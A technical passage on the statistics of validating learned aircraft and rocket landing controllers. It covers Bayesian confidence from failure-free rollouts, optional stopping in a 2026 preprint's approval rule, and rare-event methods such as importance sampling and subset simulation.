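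By the same arithmetic, a million clean rollouts bring the worst-case chance of failure on the next landing down to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. The test raised confidence in 10⁻⁶ by only six percentage points, but it reduced this chance nearly 3,000-fold. Random rollouts are good at exposing a bad controller but poor at distinguishing a good one from an excellent one. Which of these matters more depends on the decision, though passengers arguably care about the next landing.

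A single failure during the test drops the worst-case confidence to zero and keeps it there, because the sceptic can put the 90% at an f of exactly zero, where a failure is impossible. One failure then disproves the good case. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by adding a floor, a value below which f cannot lie. For cars they suggest 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre or an engine can always fail. With that floor in the landing example, reaching a worst-case confidence of 95% takes about 21.5 million rollouts if one of them fails, compared with 830,000 if none does.

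Raising the floor, which is the minimum failure probability, to 10⁻⁹ reduces the 21.5 million to 7.7 million. A controller with an f of 10⁻¹⁵ would practically never fail in a test of this length, so a single failure is very strong evidence against it, whereas a controller with an f of 10⁻⁹ might have failed by chance. A fairly high floor is easy to defend for landings because there are gusts that no controller can cope with.

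These figures assume that the engineers leave the controller alone after the failure. If they repair it, the more cautious policy is to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair achieved nothing, according to a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that Salako and Muhammad cite. The engineers will be tempted to discard the failure and start again from zero instead. In the example with 46 demands and a uniform prior, the cautious policy raises the total from 4,602 to 9,229. Neither policy allows for a repair that makes the controller worse.

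### Where the prior confidence may come from

Everything above rests on the 90%, and people disagree about whether anyone is entitled to such a number.

Zhao and colleagues think that a developer can sometimes justify confidence in a system before testing it. A self-driving car may contain a separate safety system that only stops the vehicle. This system can be simple and need not use machine learning, and engineers can verify it by conventional means. The developer's prior confidence is then mainly in the safety system and much less in the neural network. A landing controller could similarly be paired with a conventional monitor that orders a go-around when the approach goes out of bounds. Zhao and colleagues also accept simulations as a source of prior confidence, since the test they have in mind takes place on the road. Simulations can't serve as that source when the test itself consists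 of simulated landings, because the same rollouts would count twice.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how an assessor might choose the target and the prior confidence that the software meets it. The target (here 10⁻⁷) comes from the safety requirements of the whole system. The confidence comes from experts who have looked at independent test results, the rigour of the development and the record of comparable systems. The American nuclear risk study NUREG-1150 questioned experts about quantities that nobody could measure well, using formal procedures that let others check the reasoning. Salako and Muhammad concede that the evidence may not point to one correct value, and recommend repeating the calculation with every defensible value. In the landing example, a million clean rollouts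 raise prior confidences of 80% and 95% to 91% and 98%, while 100 leave them unchanged to the nearest percent.

Littlewood and Strigini were much less hopeful in 1993. They examined the argument that a product deserves trust because the same development method has worked before. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds again is

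$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Eight successes out of eight would give exactly the 90% needed here. But each success must be a controller known to have an f of at most 10⁻⁷, and establishing that for one controller takes about 30 million clean landings at 95% confidence. The previous controllers must also resemble the new one, and there is no accepted measure of resemblance. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, and if so, how similar. The question is even harder to answer for a neural network trained by a method that is a few years old.

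In their view, a mathematical proof also leaves some uncertainty. It can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

Some critics reject using probabilities to describe software reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a sceptical paper, quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures of the development process, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report meeting two kinds of opponent in the twenty years after their first paper. Some engineers they respect consider probabilities for design faults a waste of resources and an invitation to self-delusion. Others accept that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, and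 conclude that regulators were right to certify software by the way it was developed. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the two camps disagree about which practices make accidents rarer, which is itself a question about probabilities. They complain that hardly anyone collects the evidence that would answer it, such as how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false.

That complaint seems the strongest point in the dispute. Conservative inference protects an assessor against the unexamined shape of a prior, but not against stating 90% prior confidence when it should have been 50%. Salako and Muhammad acknowledged in 2025 that such partial statements strongly influence the result. It would help if assessors reported the test's contribution separately. In the landing example, a million clean rollouts multiply the odds by e⁰·⁹, or about 2.5, whatever the prior confidence was. A reader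 who doubts the prior odds of 9 to 1 can multiply their own odds by 2.5.

### What a distribution for f leaves out

Even a well-founded posterior on f describes the average failure probability over the operating distribution. If 10 of the 200 clean landings took place in strong gusts, the posterior mean failure probability in strong gusts, based on those 10 landings alone, is 8.3% under a uniform prior, compared with 0.5% overall. If sensor icing never occurred in the test, the posterior for landings with icing is the same as the prior. A team can keep a separate posterior for each condition that it has thought of and recorded.

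A calculation that looks cautious can be unreliable if it leaves out such detail. Salako and Muhammad studied this in 2026 with a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. As long as it made no errors, it didn't matter whether the assessor distinguished between the two. But suppose it makes one error after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. An assessor who knows only that one error occurred needs roughly 10¹⁰ further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. One who knows which kind it was, and has a floor for each kind, needs about 10¹³. If the assessor has a floor only for the two kinds together, no number of further correct decisions is enough.

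Knowing which type of error occurred makes the worst case worse because a sceptic can then argue that almost all of a good monitor's rare errors are of the other type, so this error suggests a bad monitor. An assessor who doesn't know the error types can't avoid the problem by ignoring them. Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the confidence for every possible combination of error types and using the lowest. Landing failures come in more than two types, and a test report that gives only their total can lead an assessor to ignore these differences too.

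Conditions that persist from one trial to the next cause a different problem. In another calculation, Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about whether the trials were independent. The worst-case confidence at first rose with the number of clean trials, then fell towards zero. A very long clean run may mean that the system is good, but it may also mean that conditions have been benign throughout, and the second explanation becomes more likely relative to the first as the run gets longer.

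Neither f nor its posterior accounts for severity. A slightly long touchdown and a crash each add 1 to the first parameter of the Beta distribution, and a landing that barely stays within the limits adds 1 to the second, like any other success.

Like the zero-failure bound, the posterior applies only to the simulated aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that fast computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and that confidence was now limited by doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges the results. Suppose an engineer is 95% sure that the simulator and its operating distribution are close enough to reality, and can claim no confidence in the real aircraft if they aren't. The 96% confidence from a million clean rollouts then supports only about 91% confidence in the real aircraft. Further clean rollouts could raise that to 95% at most.

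## An experiment with learned landing controllers and 100 rollouts

*Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, a May 2026 preprint by Fei Jiang and Lei Yang, proposes a rule for deciding whether to approve a controller given a posterior for f, and applies the rule to twelve learned controllers.

The simulator is deliberately simple. A vehicle with two landing legs moves in a vertical plane, and the controller sets its thrust and pitch. Each rollout randomizes the starting height, speed and pitch, as well as sensor noise, actuator response and outside disturbances. A landing succeeds if the vehicle touches down near the target and nearly level, with both speeds within tolerance and both legs on the ground.

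Jiang and Yang trained the controllers with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and SAC (soft actor-critic). Both adjust the controller's network to collect more of a numerical reward. They tested twelve checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Ten come from PPO, saved every million simulated time steps up to 10 million, and two come from SAC, saved after 1 and 2 million. They froze each checkpoint during its test and used fresh rollouts, because training rollouts can make a controller look better than it is.

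### The rule and its decisions

The requirement is a success rate of at least 95%, which means a failure rate f of at most 5%. The rule starts from a uniform prior and updates it after every rollout, as in the previous section. From rollout 30 on, a controller is approved if the posterior probability that it meets the requirement is at least 95%, and rejected if that probability is at most 5%. Otherwise it flies another rollout. A controller that has been neither approved nor rejected after 100 rollouts stays undecided.

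Under the rule, four failures in the first 30 rollouts lead to rejection. Approval takes 58 rollouts with no failures or 92 with one. With two failures, it would take 123, which is over the budget.

Nine checkpoints failed, two stayed undecided and one passed. These are some of the reported results:

| Checkpoint | Success rate | Posterior probability that f ≤ 5% | Stopped at rollout | Decision |
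|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-2M | 89.8% | 0.0123 | 32 | Rejected |
| PPO-7M | 94.1% | 0.2415 | 100 | Undecided |
| PPO-8M | 87.2% | 0.0005 | 30 | Rejected |
| PPO-10M | 95.7% | 0.5729 | 100 | Undecided |
| SAC-1M | 88.0% | 0.0016 | 30 | Rejected |
| SAC-2M | 99.0% | 0.9645 | 74 | Approved |

A naive rule that approves any controller with an observed success rate above 95% would approve PPO-10M, although the posterior probability that it is good enough is only slightly above 50%. If PPO-10M kept succeeding in 96% of its landings, it would need roughly 1,300 rollouts for the Bayesian rule to approve it. Those rollouts would probably take little compute compared with 10 million time steps of training. PPO-10M is the only one of the twelve checkpoints that the naive rule approves and the Bayesian rule does not, so the experiment supports the Bayesian rule less strongly than the preprint suggests.

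The numbers are not quite consistent. The posteriors for PPO-10M, PPO-7M and SAC-2M are exactly what 96, 94 and 99 successes in 100 rollouts would give. But 100 rollouts can't produce a success rate of 95.7% or 94.1%, so those rates presumably come from another, larger set. The posteriors of the rejected checkpoints in the table also match whole numbers of successes in 100 rollouts, even though their tests are supposed to have ended around rollout 30.

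SAC-2M's test reportedly stopped at rollout 74, but no sequence of results leads to approval there under the stated rule. If its first 58 landings had all succeeded, the rule would have approved it at rollout 58. If one of them had failed, the posterior at rollout 74 would have been at most 89%, and approval could not have come before rollout 92. This discrepancy doesn't change which checkpoints look good, but it makes the reported stopping times unreliable for calculating how many rollouts the method saves.

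### Checking after every rollout

The rule gives a controller up to 71 chances to pass, one after each rollout from the 30th to the 100th. Consider a controller whose success rate is exactly 95%, so that it only just meets the requirement. It passes at rollout 58 if it has had no failure, which has a probability of

$$0.95^{58} \approx 5.1\%$$

It passes at rollout 92 if it has had exactly one failure, and that failure must have come in the first 58 rollouts, since otherwise the test would already have ended:

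$$58 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{91} \approx 2.7\%$$

A controller with a success rate of exactly 95% has a 7.8% chance of passing overall. With a single check at rollout 100 that allowed at most one failure, it would pass 3.7% of the time. A controller just below 95% has almost the same chance of passing, and approving it would be a mistake.

| True success rate | Passes at rollout 58 | Passes at rollout 92 | Passes in all |
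|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 94% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| 95% | 5.1% | 2.7% | 7.8% |
| 98% | 31% | 18% | 49% |
| 99% | 56% | 23% | 79% |

The rule also often fails to approve good controllers. A controller that succeeds 98% of the time passes only about half of all tests, although most of the other tests end undecided rather than in rejection. Jiang and Yang leave the study of wrongful rejection to later work, along with repeating the whole test many times to see how often it approves a bad controller.

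Robotics has the same problem with repeated checks. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons between two robot controllers. When they applied a conventional test after every trial, instead of once at the end as intended, its false positive rate exceeded the 5% limit. Their own method, STEP, fixes the maximum number of trials in advance and divides the 5% evenly among them. Like Jiang and Yang's rule, it can end without a decision.

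### Does the posterior need correcting?

A Bayesian can reply that repeated checking is not a problem, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the results, not on why the tester stopped. After 58 clean rollouts, the posterior is the same whether the tester planned to run 58 or checked after each one. If the controllers' failure rates really followed the uniform prior, about 95% of approved controllers would meet the requirement, however often the tester checked.

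This reply depends on believing the prior. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, accept it from someone who believes the prior enough to bet on it, but most priors used in practice are conventions. When they asked several Bayesians whether they would take a bet that the popular Jeffreys prior makes favourable, most said no. Another problem with the Jeffreys prior here is that its formula depends on the stopping rule. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) similarly notes that the guarantee holds only on average over a prior that may not fully reflect anyone's beliefs.

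The uniform prior does badly on the betting test because it assigns a 50% probability to a controller failing more than half its landings. Only one of the twelve checkpoints, the one saved after the first million steps, failed that often.

Suppose a team is far into training, and 90% of its candidate controllers succeed 94% of the time while the other 10% succeed 99% of the time. Of the controllers that pass Jiang and Yang's rule, 31% would be below the requirement, although the posterior probability of this is 5% or less for each one. With a single check at rollout 100, the share would be 16%. The prior is equally wrong in both cases, but the error does more harm when the team checks repeatedly. In De Heide and Grünwald's simulations, optional stopping also made the results more sensitive to the choice of prior.

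A frequentist would set the threshold so that the whole procedure, including every check of the results along the way, rarely approves a bad controller. Clinical trials often do this even when they use posteriors. Stallard, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, work through a trial of a treatment that has to succeed in more than half of patients. They use a uniform prior, and doctors check the results after 25, 50, 75 and 100 patients. To keep the false positive rate at 5%, the posterior probability required to declare the treatment successful has to rise to 97.7%.

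SAC-2M would lose its approval under the same adjustment. Any threshold low enough to accept one failure in 100 rollouts also approves a controller with a success rate of exactly 95% more than 5% of the time. A threshold of 96.5% reduces this false approval rate to 3.6%, but SAC-2M's posterior is 96.45%. If the plan had been a single check at rollout 100, the same 99 successes would have passed a test with a false approval rate of 3.7%. A Bayesian would find this absurd because the landings are the same, but a frequentist treats the plan as part of the test because it determines how many chances a bad controller gets to pass. With a default prior, the frequentist figure seems safer to rely on.

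Some tests allow unlimited looks from the start. N-SCORE, the method that Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, propose for comparing two robot controllers, works like a gambler's account. It starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the balance changes by the factor

$$1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

Here r₁ and r₀ are the new and old controllers' scores, each between 0 and 1, and ξ is a stake chosen using the earlier results. If the new controller is no better, the account doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore check the account after every trial and stop once it reaches 20.

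A version for a single landing controller multiplies the account by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, after each success and by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, after each failure. At a success rate of 95%, the average factor is exactly 1, and for worse controllers it is lower. The account reaches 20 after 73 clean rollouts, or after 113 rollouts with one failure. SAC-2M's 99 successes in 100 rollouts bring it to 11.9, below the required 20. Abraham Wald devised this test. It requires 15 more clean rollouts than Jiang and Yang's rule, but it needs no prior and allows any number of looks at the results.

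### Picking the best of twelve

Testing twelve checkpoints gives chance more opportunities, just as testing one retrained version after another does. If twelve controllers all had a success rate of exactly 95% and the tests were independent, at least one would pass with a probability of

$$1-(1-0.078)^{12} \approx 62\%$$

At 94% each, the figure is still 39%. The actual risk in the experiment was lower, because most checkpoints were far below 95% and checkpoints from the same training run are unlikely to be independent. But training tends to produce many controllers close to the team's target, so the bad case is plausible.

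The standard remedy divides the 5% among the candidates, which leaves 0.42% for each. A controller then needs 107 rollouts without a failure to pass, so none can pass with only 100 rollouts.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less wasteful way to divide the allowed error when ranking several robot controllers. Ranking twelve, for example, would mean 66 pairwise comparisons. Each comparison starts with a share of the allowed error. Once a comparison is decided, its share passes to those still undecided, and the method runs new trials where they are likely to help most. Earlier evidence, such as simulator results, can determine the initial shares. If that evidence is wrong, the ranking takes more trials, but the bound on the probability of a mistake still holds. In the paper's experiments, the method needed up to 50% fewer trials on real robots than other rigorous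 methods.

At one extreme, the team fixes in advance the order in which it will test its candidates, gives each the full 5%, and stops at the first one that doesn't pass. The order then matters a great deal. A team that put PPO-10M first would have stopped there and never tested SAC-2M.

For simulated landings, a simpler solution is to use the first 100 rollouts only to choose a checkpoint, then test that checkpoint on new rollouts. Roboticists work hard to avoid a second test because it might take days on a real robot, but there seems to be little reason to avoid one in a simulator.

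### Choosing by reward

Teams often choose a checkpoint by its reward, which is what training improves. Jiang and Yang found that reward generally rose during PPO training, while the success rate went up and down. It was 89.8% after 2 million steps, 78.9% after 4 million, 94.1% after 7 million and 87.2% after 8 million. Some of this variation may be chance. If the last two figures come from 94 and 87 successes in 100 rollouts, as the posteriors imply, they differ by only 1.7 standard errors. But unsafe touchdowns also occurred in individual rollouts with comparatively high rewards.

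Reward accumulates over the whole flight, whereas safety depends on meeting every limit at touchdown. The tolerance for vertical speed in the experiment is 0.15. A controller that flies a smooth approach but touches down at 0.16 has failed, yet it may earn more reward than one that wobbles on the way down and lands within the limit at 0.10. Training favours the first controller unless the designer adds a large penalty for crossing the limit, and even then a high average reward can hide a few bad landings.

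Graded scores have a similar weakness. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues found that scoring partial progress distinguished two robot controllers faster than pass or fail did. Landings could naturally be scored by their distance from each limit. But their test, N-SCORE, compares averages, and a controller with a better average margin can still have a longer tail of bad landings. The test would then favor the more dangerous controller with high statistical confidence.

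### Five percent and one in a million

Even if the approval of SAC-2M is sound, it supports only a modest claim. The posterior mean for f is 2%, so about one in 50 simulated landings is expected to fail, while the European touchdown limits allow about one in a million. The simulator is also not designed to reproduce real aircraft dynamics.

With only 100 rollouts, this test can't separate controllers in that range, and checking a requirement of 10⁻⁶ would take about as many rollouts without a failure as the zero-failure bound does. Better stopping rules don't help much. In one simulated robot task that Snyder, Hancock and colleagues used, one controller never succeeded and the other succeeded 3% of the time, and STEP still needed 225 trials of each to tell them apart.

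Jiang and Yang chose 95% as a representative requirement and 100 rollouts as an illustrative sample size. They list estimating rare failures as future work.

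## Simulations that make failures more frequent

Estimating a failure probability f of 10⁻⁶ to within 10% takes about 100 million random rollouts, nearly all of them uneventful landings. Engineers can avoid most of these rollouts by making bad conditions more frequent in the simulation and correcting the estimate to account for the change. Importance sampling corrects the estimate by weighting the rollouts. Subset simulation expresses the small probability as a product of several larger ones.

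### Weighting each rollout

In importance sampling, the conditions x come from a density q(x) that favours extremes, instead of from the operating distribution p(x). Multiplying and dividing by q leaves f unchanged:

$$f=\int I(x)\,p(x)\,dx=\int I(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx$$

The last integral is an average over rollouts drawn from q, so the estimate is

$$\hat f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,w(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

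If q produces a certain gust a thousand times as often as it really occurs, each rollout with that gust counts as a thousandth of a rollout. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals f on average, as long as q gives some probability to every condition in which the controller can fail.

Suppose a controller fails only when the crosswind from the left exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, which happens about once in a million landings. An engineer draws the wind from a normal distribution with the same spread but centred on 4.75 standard deviations. About half the rollouts now fail, and each failure has a weight of at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. About 540 rollouts are enough to estimate the failure probability with a coefficient of variation of 10%.

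The engineer can also reuse these rollouts for a different wind model, because p affects only the weights. If the real wind's spread is 10% wider, reweighting raises the estimate to about 7.9 × 10⁻⁶.

Now suppose the controller also fails in equally strong crosswinds from the right. The true f doubles, but q gives those winds a probability of about 10⁻²¹, and a rollout with such a wind would have a weight of around 10¹⁵. The estimate is still unbiased, but only because its expected value includes these extremely rare, heavily weighted rollouts. In practice, every test returns about half the right value, and repeated tests agree closely.

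Usually the problem is milder, and a few rollouts with large weights dominate the estimate. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) monitors this with the effective sample size. To calculate it, scale the weights to add up to 1, then take the reciprocal of the sum of their squares. The result ranges from 1, when one rollout has all the weight, to the number of rollouts, when the weights are equal.

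Having many inputs makes uneven weights more likely, because the weight of a rollout is the product of the weights of its inputs. Widening the distribution of one normally distributed input by 10% reduces the effective sample size by only 1.5%. Widening 130 such inputs by 10% divides it by about 7, and widening all 130 by 50% divides it by 26 billion.

### The X-59 landings

Ouellette applied importance sampling to the X-59, a piloted NASA aircraft designed to fly faster than sound without a loud boom, in *Using Importance Sampling Monte Carlo to Analyze Aircraft Takeoff and Landing*. Each simulated landing began a tenth of an inch above the runway, so Ouellette could set the speed, sink rate and bank at touchdown directly. The study so covers the touchdown and the seconds after it, but not the approach.

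Ouellette simulated 2,000 landings, drawing each of 130 uncertain parameters from a version of its distribution with more weight at the extremes. The added weight was usually at both ends, because it was unclear which extreme would be dangerous. In three landings the aircraft lifted off again. In all three, the landing speed was high and the nose had a strong tendency to rise.

The weighted results give a probability of about 10⁻⁵ for lifting off again, which Ouellette calls "likely not accurate". With three failures, the coefficient of variation would be about 58% even if their weights were equal, and unequal weights make it larger. But plain simulation would have needed hundreds of thousands of landings to find this case. Knowing which combination leads to failure is useful even without an accurate probability, because the control room can warn the pilot not to land fast if the nose turns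 out to rise more than expected.

Ouellette estimates that importance sampling needed between a half and a tenth of the runs that plain simulation would have taken. This is a small saving compared with the crosswind example, and the number of parameters probably explains much of it. With the setting Ouellette chose, a parameter with a uniform distribution divides the effective sample size by 1.07. If all 130 parameters were uniform, the 2,000 landings would have an expected effective sample size below one. (Normally distributed parameters do slightly worse.)

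The published weights also suggest that a few landings dominated. If the weights were equal, each landing would count for 5 × 10⁻⁴ of the total, but Ouellette reports that three-quarters of the weights lay between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. Those 1,500 landings together account for at most 1.5% of what the weights should add up to.

Widening only the inputs that matter would keep the weights more even. In Ouellette's takeoff simulations, error in the angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which air meets the wing, accounted for 95% of the variation in the peak angle. An engineer who learned this from a first set of runs could leave most other inputs at their normal spread. Ouellette also warns against pushing an input too far, because too few rollouts then fall near the edge of the failure region and the estimate comes out too low.

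### Inputs with their extremes cut off

Very large input values can break a simulation, so Ouellette capped parameters with normal or gamma distributions at a probability of 10⁻⁴. For a normal distribution, this is about 3.7 standard deviations from the mean. Gamma distributions are lopsided and suit quantities that can't fall below a minimum, such as sink rate.

For one input, this excludes very little. With ten such inputs, the probability that at least one lies outside its range is

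$$1-(1-10^{-4})^{10}\approx 10^{-3}$$

The simulation therefore leaves out about one landing in a thousand, or two if the cut removes 10⁻⁴ from each end. That share is at least a hundred times the estimated probability of lifting off again. Most of the excluded landings may be harmless, but if 1% of them ended with the aircraft back in the air, the true probability would be at least twice the estimate.

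Weighting cannot correct this, because q gives the excluded conditions zero probability. The controller that fails only in crosswinds beyond 4.75 standard deviations would have an estimated f of zero, however many rollouts it flew. If f were 10⁻², an excluded probability of 10⁻³ would hardly matter. Before the test, an engineer can check whether the exclusions matter by adding up the probabilities cut from all the inputs and comparing the sum with the f to be measured.

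### Reaching the failure in steps

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published subset simulation in 2001 for civil engineering. It requires no guess about which conditions are dangerous, but it does need a measure of how close each landing came to failing. Suppose a landing fails if the crab angle at touchdown exceeds 5°. With intermediate thresholds b₁ < b₂ < … < 5°, the failure probability is a product:

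$$f=P(>b_1)\times P(>b_2\mid\, >b_1)\times\cdots\times P(>5^\circ\mid\, >b_{m-1})$$

Six factors of 0.1 make 10⁻⁶, and a few hundred rollouts are enough to estimate a factor of 0.1. With 500 rollouts at each level, the method works as follows:

1. Fly 500 random rollouts and sort them by crab angle.
2. Set b₁ so that the worst 50 lie above it. The first factor is then 0.1.
3. Starting from those 50, generate new rollouts above b₁ until there are 500 again.
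4. Set b₂ so that the worst 50 of these lie above it, and continue in the same way until at least a tenth of the rollouts at some level exceed 5°.
5. Multiply the factors, using the share of failures as the last one.

The third step is the difficult one. The new rollouts must follow the operating distribution restricted to conditions that take the crab angle past b₁. Drawing random rollouts and discarding the rest would be as expensive as plain simulation at the higher levels. Subset simulation uses a Markov chain instead, a sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*, set out one move of the chain:

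1. Propose a small random change to each input separately, such as a slightly stronger crosswind.
2. Accept the new value if it is at least as probable as the old one under p. If it is less probable, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise keep the old value.
3. Run the simulator with the resulting set of inputs. If the crab angle exceeds b₁, this set becomes the next state. If not, the chain stays where it is, and the old state counts again.

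These rules preserve the right distribution. For any two states A and B that both exceed the threshold, the chain is in A with a frequency proportional to p(A) and accepts a move to B with probability min(1, p(B)/p(A)). Moves from A to B therefore occur in proportion to the smaller of p(A) and p(B), and so do moves from B to A. The two flows cancel, so the proportions don't change. The 50 starting states already follow the right distribution, so the chains need no warm-up.

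Changing the inputs separately matters when there are many, because changing a thousand together would almost always make the whole set less probable, and the chain would hardly move. Tiny changes produce near copies of the same landing, while the chain rejects most large ones. Zuev and colleagues recommend a size at which the chain accepts 30% to 50% of its moves. They also found that any level probability between 0.1 and 0.3 works about equally well.

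With m levels of N rollouts and a level probability p₀, the coefficient of variation c is approximately given by

$$c^2\approx\frac{m(1-p_0)}{N p_0}\,(1+\gamma)$$

where γ measures how closely successive states of a chain resemble each other. It is zero for independent rollouts.

### The Munich landing system

Mumm and colleagues used subset simulation on their automatic landing system, with six levels of 500 rollouts each. They report results for two of their seven limits, crab angle and bank angle. The aircraft exceeds a crab angle of 2.5° once in a million landings, and a bank angle of 3.6° equally often. Both limits are 5°, so the probability of exceeding each is well below the required 10⁻⁶.

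Subset simulation used about 3,000 rollouts for each limit, with a reported coefficient of variation of about 0.35 at a probability of 10⁻⁶. Plain sampling would need about 8 million rollouts for the same accuracy.

The 0.35 looks optimistic. For six levels with 500 rollouts each, the formula gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{6\times0.9}{500\times0.1}}\approx0.33$$

if all rollouts are independent, so 0.35 leaves room for almost no resemblance within the chains. Zuev and colleagues measured a much larger effect in a mathematical test problem with 1,000 inputs and a known f of 10⁻³. Independent rollouts would have given a coefficient of variation of 0.16, but 50 repetitions gave 0.28. The same degree of resemblance in the Munich chains would raise their 0.35 to about 0.56. Plain sampling would still need some 3 million rollouts to match that.

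This uncertainty makes little practical difference for the crab angle. If crab angles follow a normal distribution, tripling the estimated probability of exceeding 2.5° would raise the once-in-a-million angle only to about 2.6°.

The wind matters far more. The mean wind is capped at 5 knots, so the 2.5° margin applies only to fairly calm days. More rollouts would not extend it to windy ones.

A later paper from the same institute, *Efficient Estimation of Probability of Exceeding Performance Limits for Automatic Landing Systems* (Mishra, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2022), included more of the equipment. It applied subset simulation to the institute's DA42 research aircraft, with models of the sensors and navigation system in the loop, and aimed to estimate probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸. Going from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ adds two levels to subset simulation, or about 1,000 rollouts in the Munich set-up,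 while plain sampling needs 100 times as many rollouts.

Engineers have also used subset simulation on a prototype electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. Its limits come partly from EASA's rules for small aircraft of this type and partly from its design specifications for vertiports, the sites where they land. The initial results show how the probability of breaking a limit responds to the conditions that the simulation varies. ("What records of real landings add" covers subset simulation fed with flight data.)

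A few thousand rollouts can still be too many when tuning a controller to meet its probability limits, because every setting tried needs a new estimate. *Rare-Event Chance-Constrained Flight Control Optimization Using Surrogate-Based Subset Simulation* (Shi and Holzapfel, 2020) uses a surrogate model to decide whether the chain accepts a move and to select the rollouts it predicts to be most dangerous at each level. The real simulator then checks only those. If the surrogate selects a fifth of 500 rollouts, each additional level takes 100 real simulations instead of 450.

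### A posterior from subset simulation

Subset simulation gives a single estimate of f. Zuev and colleagues compute a posterior for f instead. They treat each level as a pass/fail test, with a uniform prior on the probability that a rollout passes the next threshold. If n of the level's N rollouts pass, the posterior for that probability is Beta(n + 1, N − n + 1). The posterior for f is the distribution of the product of these probabilities across levels, and a single Beta distribution with the same mean and variance approximates it well.

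In a run like the Munich one, 50 of 500 rollouts pass at each of six levels, so every level has the posterior Beta(51, 451). The mean of f is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, and there is a 95% probability that f is below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. The most probable value is 10⁻⁶, the same as the original estimate.

This posterior is too narrow because it treats the rollouts in a chain as independent, a simplification that Zuev and colleagues acknowledge. In the test problem with 1,000 inputs, its coefficient of variation was 0.16 instead of the measured 0.28. With a spread of 0.56 instead of 0.33, the 95% limit in the Munich example would be about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶.

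The prior also favors small values of f. Multiplying six uniform priors together gives a 0.6% probability that f is below 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.0001% under a uniform prior for f itself. Nobody can state this prior before the run, because the number of levels depends on how rare the failure turns out to be. It has little effect on the result here, because the 500 rollouts at each level outweigh it.

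### The landing rockets

In 2020, Sinha and colleagues tested a more elaborate method, neural bridge sampling, on the two rocket designs whose failure rates they had measured with 50 million plain runs. Like subset simulation, it approaches failure in steps, but it uses a gradual cutoff at each step instead of a sharp threshold. The probability of drawing a run falls exponentially with its distance from failure, and the fall gets steeper at each step.

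The method also uses gradients to steer new rollouts towards failure. These gradients measure how a small change in each gust would move the touchdown point. Between steps, a neural network transforms the samples so that neighbouring distributions overlap more, which makes the ratio between them easier to estimate.

Sinha and colleagues compared it with plain sampling and with adaptive multilevel splitting, a close relative of subset simulation. All three had the same number of simulator runs. The table shows the typical error over ten repetitions:

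| Test | f | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer rocket | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Other rocket | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Car on a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |

For the safer rocket, plain sampling would need about 108 times as many runs to match neural bridge sampling, and about 34 times as many to match splitting. Most of the gain therefore came from working in steps, which engineers can do without gradients or a neural network. Gusts at high and medium altitude caused most of the failures, so engineers could also see what to work on.

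Splitting can do worse than plain sampling, as it did with the car. The car has to climb a hill under the control of a neural network that other researchers had formally verified for a range of starting positions, always from rest. Sinha and colleagues gave it a small random starting speed, and it failed in 16 of a million runs. The failures occupy a thin, irregular region of the possible starting conditions, where the chains move poorly. A landing controller could have a similar failure region, and its engineers might not know.

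### Failures in separate regions

A controller can fail in several unrelated ways. A hard touchdown may result from an altimeter error that delays the flare or from a downward gust just above the runway. The two sets of conditions can be far apart, with safe landings in between.

Subset simulation can lose one of the two failure regions at an early level. Suppose the gust causes only one in 200 of the landings beyond the first threshold but most of those beyond the last. There is then a probability of 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%, that none of the 50 starting states is a gust landing. The chains take small steps and rarely cross the safe conditions between the two regions, so such a run usually ends with an estimate for the altimeter error alone. The estimate's coefficient of variation does not show that the gust failures are missing. In ten runs with fresh random numbers, there is about a 92% chance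 that at least one starts with a gust landing, and a large disagreement between runs is a reason to look for a second region.

Importance sampling has the same weakness when q has a single centre. Helal and Elvira tested methods on a mathematical system with four failure regions and an f of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. One existing method found only two of the regions, even though it used four sampling distributions.

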